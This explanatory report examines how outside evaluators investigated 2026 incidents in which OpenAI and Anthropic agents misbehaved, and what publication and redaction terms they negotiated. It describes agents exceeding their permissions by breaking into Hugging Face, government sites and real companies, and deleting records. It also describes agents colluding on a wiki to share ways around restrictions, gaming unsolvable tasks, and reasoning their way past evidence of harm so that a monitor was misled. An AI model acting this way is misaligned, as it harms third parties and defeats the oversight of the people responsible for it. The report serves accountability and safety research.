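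The security company CrowdStrike might have given readers an independent check on some of OpenAI's account. On 29 July OpenAI wrote that CrowdStrike and other advisers were helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done on its own network and on Hugging Face's, and of the effects on third parties. The technical report describes their job as "to validate key findings" and to help identify improvements. OpenAI does not list those findings or say whether CrowdStrike agreed with all of them, and the report includes no statement from CrowdStrike. The report says CrowdStrike was among the experts "retained to assist counsel", an arrangement that can bring an expert's work under legal privilege. The task described in July did not cover why staff let the run continue or how training had shaped the agents, so CrowdStrike's involvement adds little support to those parts of the report.

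### How the companies corrected themselves

OpenAI put its dated July updates above the original post and left the old text in place, so readers can see that it called the system a "pre-release model" on 21 July and, a week later, an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The correction was commercially convenient, and because it is dated, anyone can look for evidence for or against it.

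The same update also said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. OpenAI later disclosed in the technical report that on 19 July a different internal model had used keys and code left behind by earlier agents to regain administrator access to OpenAI's own systems. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next model, although its later training was different. The July statement was true because it covered only the attack on Hugging Face, but anyone who had taken it as reassurance about Astra did not learn of the 19 July incident for another month. The technical report does not list the earlier statements it corrects or qualifies.

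Hugging Face revised its timeline. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes changes to the stated duration of the attack and to the description of the stolen datasets. skybrian's forum post, *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, copies the timeline's opening and shows why the duration needed attention. The opening starts with the roughly two and a half days that the agents spent inside Hugging Face's infrastructure, but the recovered actions span about four and a half days because the agents had started work elsewhere.

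An edit on 30 July corrected a more sensitive point about who had been running the outside test environment that the agents used as a base. An unknown third party had been running it, and the maintainers of ExploitGym were not involved. The same edit replaced wording about answer keys with a weaker statement that five customer datasets had names and files suggesting a connection to the benchmark. Dubach dates this edit but not the earlier edit to the duration. Both edits made the timeline more accurate, but once wording is replaced, readers need a saved copy or a record of changes to see what the company first believed. Dubach argues for dated corrections for this reason, and investigators need them too, because what a company believed on a given day may be evidence.

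### Evidence that OpenAI did not control

OpenAI's bracketed remark about other evaluations had hinted at more activity, and outsiders were the first to describe some of it. On 4 September researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published about 18,000 posts that agents had left on a nearly abandoned German wiki, where they shared answers to research tasks and ways around their restrictions. Collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* reports that OpenAI employees found out about the wiki and that activity fell sharply a day later. It ended in late June, less than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged on 5 September that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It could fairly answer that its August report was about a different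 incident. On 16 September it announced a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed six more safety incidents, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

A week later the research lab Transluce published findings from a source that OpenAI did not control. The agents had limited internet access, so they had been using other people's websites as go-betweens. One was urlquery.net, a security service that visits a web address on request and publishes a record of the visit. An agent could use it to fetch a page that it could not reach directly. The records stayed online, and Transluce searched them for patterns that looked like the work of agents. It found about 30,000 visits between November 2025 and September 2026 that agents may have requested.

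It was harder to work out whose agents they were. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, compared the agents' targets, methods and timing with those of OpenAI's confirmed agents on the German wiki. One unusual technique, packing a custom program into a web address, appeared in thousands of requests from mid-April. These requests targeted many of the same data sources as the wiki agents, and collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. This is good circumstantial evidence of a common origin. On this kind of evidence, Transluce linked OpenAI's agents to two of three hacking attempts, against the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It did not directly link them to the third, against a University of New Mexico library, and it was less sure that the scans from November 2025 involved the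 same agents.

Transluce saw no sign that any of the attempts had succeeded, but warned that the public records were incomplete. A breach in Australia showed why that warning mattered. On the day Transluce published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had gained unauthorised access to a government health statistics website, which OpenAI acknowledged. Transluce had found attempts against the Australian institute on 20 and 21 June, but the breach happened on 18 June, according to Metz, Stone and Bleiberg in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data*.

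On 25 September OpenAI said that it had notified "dozens" of organisations whose websites its models might have affected, and that its review would take months. It confirmed that agents had read public information on the websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It had found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to the SEC's systems. Huamani and Burke (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that Transluce had alerted OpenAI to some of the agents' activity on US government websites. OpenAI's review was already under way, so outsiders cannot tell how much of this it would have disclosed without Transluce's alert.

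That same day Transluce said that agents had also attempted a crude hack on a Department of Education website. Its full account, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), draws on a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request. On 17 June agents sent more than 200,000 requests to the department's site. One contained text that would make a badly protected database ignore its normal filters, but the attempt failed and the department found no impact on its systems. Transluce concluded that the agents were probably trying to answer a public benchmark question about school counsellors and racial bullying, because the requests matched the question's year, states and measure. More than 10,000 requests also carried a tag beginning with "oai".

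The tag is suggestive, though anyone could have added it. Other cases offered less evidence of who was responsible. Thirteen of 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada carried attack code, but Transluce did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. By October, Transluce's *Incident Investigations* included a case in which both the model and its operator were unknown. A public archive can record what an agent requested, but responsibility remains an inference unless the agent leaves an identifying mark or the developer confirms the agent was its own.

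Asymmetric Security, a security company, spent 48 hours examining the public records and found that agents had entered some staging environments, where developers test websites before release. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) adds that some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible, and that public information alone was not enough to rule out access to sensitive data. Like Transluce, the investigators could confirm some activity more easily than they could rule out further activity.

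### What only OpenAI could know

Outside records were most useful for checking dates and effects on other organisations. Hugging Face could establish from its own systems that the agents had read a secret object containing 136 keys, and that no unauthorised software had reached its users. Comparing its timeline with OpenAI's also shows an apparent discrepancy. Dubach reports that Hugging Face dates the first recovered command run with root access (full control of the machine) on the outside test environment to 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table puts the first confirmed root access in what appears to be the same environment at 11:34. The companies may have had different logs or counted different events.

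Outsiders have a much harder time working out the agents' reasons. Just before the attempt on the Department of Education, agents submitted unusual state numbers, such as -1 and 999, and Transluce could not tell why without seeing their reasoning. The researchers who found the wiki could not establish whether those agents had been in training or in a test. OpenAI has records that would probably answer both questions. It also has the only internal evidence of the alert on 27 June and the advice to let the run continue, neither of which would have left a trace on Hugging Face's servers or in a web archive.

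Even the records inside OpenAI may become less useful. In a letter to the company on 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal warned that changes it was making could make the same investigations harder in future, and asked for answers by 24 September (Blumenthal, 2026).

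## Publication terms that evaluators have proposed

Greenblatt and the METR researchers agreed with OpenAI on their questions, access and redaction rules eight days after the company admitted responsibility for the attack. The investigators had little time to negotiate and little leverage. Evaluators would prefer to have such terms ready before an incident. Since late 2025 they have published questions that an investigation should answer, tests for judging redactions, and policies on money and conflicts of interest, all of which companies are free to refuse.

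### What a complete report has to answer

METR published its framework for investigating incidents on 28 July 2026. According to METR's *Updates* page, it covers the questions to answer, the access this might require and how to share the findings. The questions fall into two groups: what the agents did and how far it went, and what caused it. The Decoder reports that METR also wants companies to log such incidents systematically and reserve deep investigations for the worst. Some such sorting is necessary because METR had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

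*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* applies safety engineering to the same problem and divides causes into three kinds. System factors are present before anyone uses the agent, in its training data, its learning methods, its standing instructions or the code that connects it to tools. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as an unclear task, a faulty tool or a web page containing hostile text. Cognitive errors are failures in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does. System and contextual factors cause these errors, which come last in the chain.

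In the Hugging Face attack, the impossible tasks were a contextual factor. The agents made a cognitive error in believing that the scorer would check how they had got their answers. Training that had rewarded similar behaviour was a system factor, but the outside team could not examine that training.

The table pairs the questions from both frameworks with evidence that could answer them.

| Question | Evidence needed |
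|---|---|
| Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards switched on? | Activity logs and system documentation |
| How did the agent's reasoning develop, and did it try to deceive people? | Complete transcripts, including written reasoning |
| Did several copies of the model work together? | Transcripts from all of them, and the messages they exchanged |
| Did a tool, or something the agent read, set off the behaviour? | Information about the tools and what they returned to the agent |
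| Would the agent have done something worse in other circumstances? | The ability to run the model in similar situations |
| Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour, and did it appear suddenly? | Searches of the training data, and interviews with the staff who ran the training |
| Would the company's planned fixes remove the cause? | Details of the fixes, and the ability to test them on the model |

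For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. These would be expensive for a large model, but without an experiment of this kind, the stated cause of an incident may be only an informed guess. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI had all the evidence but could say only that several changes that had looked beneficial individually "may have played a part" in combination. An outside report that names a single cause after a few days of reading transcripts warrants more caution than OpenAI's account.

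Investigators can read only what the company has kept. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* therefore makes separate recommendations on what an incident report should include and on what developers should retain and give investigators on request. An access agreement could not have recovered the messages that OpenAI erased when it replaced its internal repository.

Both frameworks are weaker on the people involved. METR's questions, as The Decoder lists them, concern the agents, their training and the safeguards around them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* borrows from a scheme for classifying aviation accidents that has separate levels for unsafe supervision and organisational practices, but the paper's own three kinds of cause include neither. An investigation could therefore answer every question in the table without explaining why OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym run continue. A complete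 report would also need to establish who knew what, when, and what they decided, which would require internal messages as well as interviews.

### Redactions and the statement about them

To write a redaction summary statement, the investigators first reach their conclusions using everything they have seen. The company then requests removals, and the investigators judge whether each one takes out something important to those conclusions. If none does, they write a short assurance at the head of the report. If one does, they mark the gap where it occurs or "qualify" the assurance, the term financial auditors use when they sign off accounts with reservations.

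METR used such a statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. The statement, at the top of the report, is unqualified for all four companies except where the text notes otherwise. METR explains in a footnote that it noted a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. The companies removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported key claims, but METR did not qualify the statement for any of these.

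Leaving out facts that would not change a report's conclusions is a reasonable way to keep it readable, but this test sets a high bar for inclusion. Omitting one anecdote seldom changes a conclusion, while omitting ten might change a reader's sense of how often something happens. The test also depends on the investigators' own conclusions. Suppose they judge a risk to be low for three reasons, and the company removes a fact that weakens one of them. The investigators may honestly consider the fact unimportant because the other two reasons are enough for them, but a reader who finds those two unconvincing would want to know it.

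In November 2026, Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, obtained terms from OpenAI that partly address this problem. The agreement appears in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by Mowshowitz (thezvi). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It will also list the questions it could not assess, which a redaction summary statement does not cover.

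The same agreement has a stricter rule for conversations with staff. Apollo may publish information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from having an employee's mistake published as fact. It also gives the company some control over the evidence most likely to embarrass it, because staff are often the only source on what managers knew.

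### Four tests for a company's redactions

Investigators can also review the redactions that a company makes in its own report. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, does this for Anthropic's assessment of whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The assessment concerns a risk rather than an incident, but the tests would suit either. METR had first used them in an October 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic report. Anthropic gave METR the full text, including five passages missing from the public version, and METR applied four criteria:

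- **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
- **Justification:** whether METR agreed with the reasons that the company gave in public.
- **Balance:** whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
- **Materiality:** whether any redaction was material to METR's substantive disagreements with the report.

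Anthropic had attributed four of the redactions to intellectual property and one to public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, although it was commercially sensitive, and that the label on the public-safety redaction should have included "operational security". It judged that publishing any of the five passages would have harmed Anthropic to some degree without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it thought Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little harm to itself.

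These complaints are minor. Readers of a redacted document usually have to imagine the worst or take the company's word, but here someone outside the company had read the missing passages and could report that most of the labels were fair. Tests of justification and balance also catch an abuse that a redaction summary statement misses. A company might remove an embarrassing but unimportant paragraph and call it a trade secret, and the summary statement could still contain no sign of a problem.

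The materiality test covers only the points on which METR disagreed with Anthropic, so a redacted passage that had persuaded METR to agree would pass. METR partly makes up for this by stating that the redacted information did not have a large influence on its conclusions, and by trying to indicate where non-public material informed its views.

None of the four criteria covers information that a company never included in its report. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and METR did not review whether each piece of that information should have been in the report. A company that expects scrutiny of its redactions can avoid some of it by including less information in the report.

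### The Frontier Risk Report and silent exit

METR negotiated the terms of the Frontier Risk Report before starting work on it and without the pressure of an incident, so the terms give a fair idea of what evaluators could get from companies in early 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and much private information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, each company approved the non-public information that METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

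No company had a right to approve the public report, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. Each received a draft one week before the planned publication date as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. A week is enough time to point out factual errors but too short for much negotiation. The companies could not stop METR from publishing a conclusion, but they could still withhold or anonymise the private evidence for it.

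The most consequential term let a company leave the pilot for any reason, without METR telling the public, at any time before the company had approved the release of any of its non-public information. The private report came before that approval, so a company could read METR's findings about itself and then decide whether to stay.

This can bias the published picture even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose that a share q of the assessed companies has a serious problem, that companies with a problem leave with probability b, and that the others leave with probability g. Among the companies that remain, the share with a problem is

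q(1 − b) / [q(1 − b) + (1 − q)(1 − g)].

If ten companies start and three have a serious problem, q is 30%. If only two of those three leave, readers see eight companies, of which one, or 12.5%, has a problem. When companies with and without problems are equally likely to leave (b = g), there is no bias on average, so exits for unrelated reasons, such as a busy legal department, don't systematically distort the results. But a company's decision to leave is probably related to its results if it has already read them.

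If readers knew which companies had left, they could take that into account, and might even think worse of a company than its findings deserved, but silent exit keeps them from knowing. METR lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but Amazon is not one of the four in the Frontier Risk Report. This is not evidence that Amazon withdrew, and a separate pilot would explain it. When companies can leave silently, outsiders cannot infer anything from an absence.

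METR acknowledges that it offered companies the option of silent exit to preserve its working relationships with them. For the same reason, it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. One can defend silent exit as necessary to get four rivals to join a process that had no template. The anonymity may also have reduced the bias, because a company that doesn't expect to be singled out has less reason to leave.

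A less damaging version would let companies withdraw only before they had seen their results. METR could also publish the number of companies that started. There are so few frontier developers that readers might guess which ones had withdrawn, which is probably why companies would resist publishing the number.

### Money, other business and a common standard

Publication terms do little good if the investigator depends on the company's money and can't risk offending it. METR accepts no funding from AI companies, and no donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI developers. It is funded mainly by other donations, plus a small contract with the European AI Office, and received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It promises to mitigate conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its assessments.

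METR accepts free tokens, which it calls significant and uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. With $71 million, it could presumably buy some of that usage, so the tokens give their providers less leverage over METR than they would over a small university group.

According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Anthropic had named Accenture, a consultancy with which it already ran a joint business group, as its first embedded evaluator. A consultancy in that position may have far more at stake in its other business with the company than in the evaluation.

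A company that negotiates separately with each evaluator can also choose the one that asks for the least, so evaluators who insist on the right to publish will lose work to those who do not. A common minimum standard would take away the company's advantage. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations, set out to provide one. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to the forum's launch in San Diego, advertised a new standard for independent evaluations and listed speakers from METR, SecureBio, Transluce and the research institute RAND, among others. METR's *Careers* page lists AEF-1 among the standards for evaluation methodology to which METR has contributed.

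Such a standard helps evaluators most when a company wants a respected name on its report, because they can refuse weak terms together and the company cannot easily replace all of them. A company that only wants to announce an outside review can hire a firm that has never joined the Forum, and most readers will not know that the firm isn't a member.

### Whether readers need the evidence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Readers would still have to trust investigators not to lie, but would not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity a month after the Hugging Face report came out, gives three reasons.

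Companies learn from each other mainly through public documents, since private exchanges between competitors are socially and legally awkward. If a report contains only the conclusion that a safeguard is adequate, other developers cannot copy the safeguard or find out whether it works on their own models. Publication also involves outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but would gain much less than company employees from faster development. Finally, publication lets readers judge the evaluator. If evaluators publish only a verdict, it is hard to tell a careful evaluator from a careless one, and a company can safely hire the evaluator most favorable to it.

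All three rest on Cotra's point that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify or disprove. Financial auditors can issue a short opinion on confidential books because accountants broadly agree on how to count revenue. An evaluator of AI agents has to decide what to measure and how much weight to give each result, and other experts might reasonably decide differently.

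The argument against full publication is that many important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. Full publication could also give attackers instructions. It could contaminate later evaluations too, because a model that has learned the questions in training will do well on the test whether or not it is safe. UK AISI, the British government's AI testing body, includes the contamination concern in its summary of the Canadian government's advice to evaluators.

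Evaluators can also gain access by agreeing to confidentiality. An evaluator that can see everything but publish only a little may reach a better verdict than one that relies only on publishable evidence. Cotra partly agrees, conceding that limited staff time and intellectual property rule out perfect transparency. The Hugging Face team published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code.

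METR's review of Anthropic's report is a good test of the two positions. Anthropic had observed that Opus 4.6 refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models. METR at first objected that Anthropic needed to analyse the cause before treating this as much evidence of safety. Anthropic then privately told METR something about the cause, and METR withdrew the objection, marking the issue as resolved by private correspondence. METR was probably right to withdraw it, but readers don't know what Anthropic said, and another expert might have found the explanation inadequate.

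Some private evidence counted against Anthropic. METR also learned details about the scale of the model's training that made it less willing to draw reassurance from the good behaviour of the previous model, Opus 4.5. An evaluator restricted to public facts would have missed this reason for doubt, which supports the case for trusted judgement.

The argument for secrecy is stronger for narrow factual questions. A competent reader can check whether a removed passage contains intellectual property and report the answer in a sentence, and METR's four criteria work roughly this way. Trusting someone else's judgement is much less satisfactory for a conclusion such as "the risk is very low", which depends on many debatable steps. For such conclusions, readers need at least the evidence for the steps on which experts are most likely to disagree. If even that evidence must stay secret, a second evaluator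 with different funding could examine the same material and publish its own conclusion.

Cotra writes that a careful reader of the Hugging Face report can interpret it almost as well as its investigators can: "your interpretation of what it means is about as good as mine". This is a generous view of the report, because OpenAI withheld much of the agents' reasoning from the public version.

### Terms that companies may decline

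Evaluators can commit to these norms by refusing company money, insisting on a redaction summary statement and declining any contract that includes a publication veto. But they cannot make a company report an incident, preserve the logs or give anyone access, and they cannot investigate incidents they have not heard of.

Evaluators' main sanction is publicity, which works best once an agreement exists. Apollo's contract allows it to tell readers that OpenAI refused to attest to a fact. An evaluator that fails to negotiate access may have no agreement to rely on. A reader commenting on METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report wrote that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

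Voluntary terms have nevertheless improved quickly. Apollo's terms limit OpenAI's redactions more tightly than the Hugging Face team's terms did a few months earlier. Anthropic has gone further by waiving its right to block METR's publications, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Public anger after the summer's incidents and competition between OpenAI and Anthropic to look responsible probably both helped.

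Companies can withdraw concessions made under such pressure once it eases. The leading developers have also signed an accord at the White House committing them to independent auditors, but Tom's Guide points out that they still have considerable control over what the auditors see, which risks the auditors investigate, and what reaches the public. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and the public. Unless companies are required to meet those standards, the ones with the most to hide have the strongest reason not to take part.

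## Anthropic's agreements with METR

Anthropic has let METR examine its work under several agreements since 2025. The agreements differ in how much control Anthropic had over what METR could publish. METR has published results under most of them, so readers can compare those results with the terms. One agreement concerns break-ins by Anthropic's models.

### Anthropic's own incident reports

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which its Claude models might have reached the internet. In each test, the model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve a secret. It was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

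In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into several outside accounts and stopped when it identified them as real.

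Anthropic published a much longer account on 9 September and added a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's system. The July search had missed a batch of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while compiling material for METR, as SecurityWeek also reported. Preparing for the outside investigation had therefore uncovered an incident before the investigation properly began. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The company found no other case of similar or worse severity, which does not rule out milder ones.

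The September account also withdrew the explanation Anthropic had given in July. The company had called the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude appeared to believe that the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. Its evidence was that Claude had repeatedly written this in its reasoning.

Anthropic tested this by restarting the Mythos 5 run from chosen points and editing the evidence the model saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding transcript, and these copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. The company now blames recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning the model read the evidence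 in whatever way let it continue. It concedes that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements.

OpenAI's Sol made a similar mistake when it adopted the view of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. One of Anthropic's newer monitoring systems would have made it too. When the company ran that system on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

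Anthropic handled the correction well. It restated the old claim, said what was wrong with it and described the experiments that had changed its mind. But a letter to Congress had also given the old explanation, attributing the incidents to the misconfiguration and not to misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, according to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's lobbying whose list of complaints Mowshowitz relays in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

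Anthropic notified the affected organisations but did not name them. Naming the victim of a break-in could lead other attackers to it, but anonymity also makes Anthropic's account harder to check. Hugging Face could publish its own timeline of OpenAI's attack, which readers could compare with OpenAI's account. Outsiders cannot ask the company whose records Opus 4.7 deleted whether Anthropic's account is right. Anthropic did release the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, the most serious one, so outsiders can check its interpretation of that incident.

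The September account does not cover some other cases. UK AISI reported one in which Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real GitHub maintainer into approving malicious code, and Anthropic promised a separate assessment of it. According to a summary published with Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic has also confirmed that Claude bypassed a paywall during an internal statistics project to collect vote totals in Georgia. No individual voter records were involved.

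### METR's investigation of the incidents

Alongside the September account, Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate all four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's staff to share confidential information with METR. It runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

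These terms are much more generous than the ones OpenAI gave the Hugging Face team, which had six days on the premises. Transcripts from other periods would let METR check whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, which OpenAI's agreement did not cover. METR could also investigate causes. Anthropic searched its training for the origin of the biased reasoning and could not identify a single root cause, though it suspects that newer training environments have reduced the problem. Anthropic has studied the fourth incident much less closely than the others, so METR's account of it may be the only detailed one.

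Infosecurity Magazine pointed out that Anthropic announced the agreement one day after the Financial Times revealed that the company had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. The agreement was probably not a response to the story, since Anthropic was already collecting transcripts for METR in August, though the announcement may have been well timed.

The eight weeks, counted from the announcement, ended on 4 November. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents. The list is incomplete, since it also lacks the Hugging Face report, but there is no sign that METR published a report on the incidents elsewhere. An extension or a dispute over the text would explain the delay, but outsiders can't tell which it is.

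### Reviews of the risk reports

METR has a longer record of reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. The work started with a pilot in 2025. METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted versions of the draft report on sabotage risk, along with other internal material. It sent Anthropic written questions and interviewed key employees, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. METR judged that the redactions were justified on balance.

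The pilot depended on Anthropic's good faith. METR was checking an argument Anthropic had written, largely using evidence Anthropic had supplied. METR warned that its practices at the time would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

METR nevertheless published an unfavourable verdict. In May 2026 it reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and development (R&D), the use of AI to build better AI. The danger is that models could improve too quickly for anyone to make them safe. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse and badly framed, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions poorly.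 METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could do all of the work.

The February report contained no redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but it relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic left out of it, including internal tests and the full survey. As in the March review, METR did not assess whether omitting this material was appropriate, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

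Anthropic's next risk report came out in August, and METR reviewed its section on misalignment in high-stakes settings on 20 October. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but let METR publish it without redactions. Mowshowitz summarised the result in a heading, which said that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR may still have written more cautiously because of the veto. Its criticism of the methodology is some evidence against this, but a company can tolerate criticism of its methods much more easily than a finding that its models are dangerous.

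Anthropic also had one of its own Claude models review the August report, which took 24 minutes. The review began by acknowledging the conflict of interest and called the text candid and largely faithful. It also criticised Anthropic for redacting an entire incident, which it described as among the most informative about the alignment of Anthropic's models, and argued that the company could have published an abstract version. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Self-review gets the lowest grade on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, so the praise offers little assurance. The criticism is more useful, because without it readers would know little about the importance of what Anthropic had removed.

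### The negotiations over editorial control

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised something similar. In the week of 12 October, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared the findings would reveal trade secrets.

Reuters returned to the subject on 15 October in a story that CNA carried as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another, who knew of past dealings with the companies, said that the disputes kept recurring because information that a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. For example, if a new training method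 makes a model more capable and harder to monitor, an honest account of the danger has to include some information about the method.

The reports relied on unnamed sources and did not include draft contracts, so it is unclear how much control each company had asked for or what it gave up. But the later terms fit the description of Anthropic's change of position. Anthropic responded by publishing its terms that same week. On 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo, which bars redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable, followed in November.

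### The terms of 15 October

Anthropic divided its outside evaluators into three levels. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can dispute them in public. METR, the only evaluator at the highest level, has similar publication rights and access close to an employee's.

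Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News. The METR staff cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, which include the three kinds of information withheld from METR staff. METR can describe the nature of a redaction and say whether it agrees with it, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

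The right to disagree in public matters most when a company's reason is weak. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had classed an ordinary embarrassment as a detail of model architecture, and Anthropic would have to defend that decision without being able to quote the passage. METR had a similar option in its March review, but with the right in the agreement, it no longer needs to negotiate for it each time.

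Legal privilege may be the broadest of the three categories. After a serious incident, a company's lawyers often direct the internal investigation, as OpenAI's did when they retained CrowdStrike. If Anthropic did the same, it could withhold much of the evidence on what managers knew from METR without breaching the agreement. METR could then report that privilege had blocked part of its inquiry, so readers would at least know where the gap was.

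At the lowest level, SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, needs permission to publish. Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and better publication rights after the review. This is a sensible way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to avoid upsetting Anthropic during the review. Publication rights would therefore be most useful to evaluators that have not yet earned them, because their future access depends on Anthropic's decision.

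Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic requires evaluators to be competent and independent. For example, they may not own its shares or receive funding from it, according to the article. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to test models and assess whether they behave as intended. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic might not count as funding, but it raises the same concern about independence.

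Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. METR's daily working conditions may well be similar, but Anthropic can choose its inspectors and decline to renew their agreement, which a bank cannot do.

### METR's assessment of 5 November

METR's most thorough work at Anthropic so far was an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It was not done under the October terms and did not concern a particular incident. Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the result.

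The central estimate in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies to well-specified tasks with gradable results. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and the team members did not all agree.

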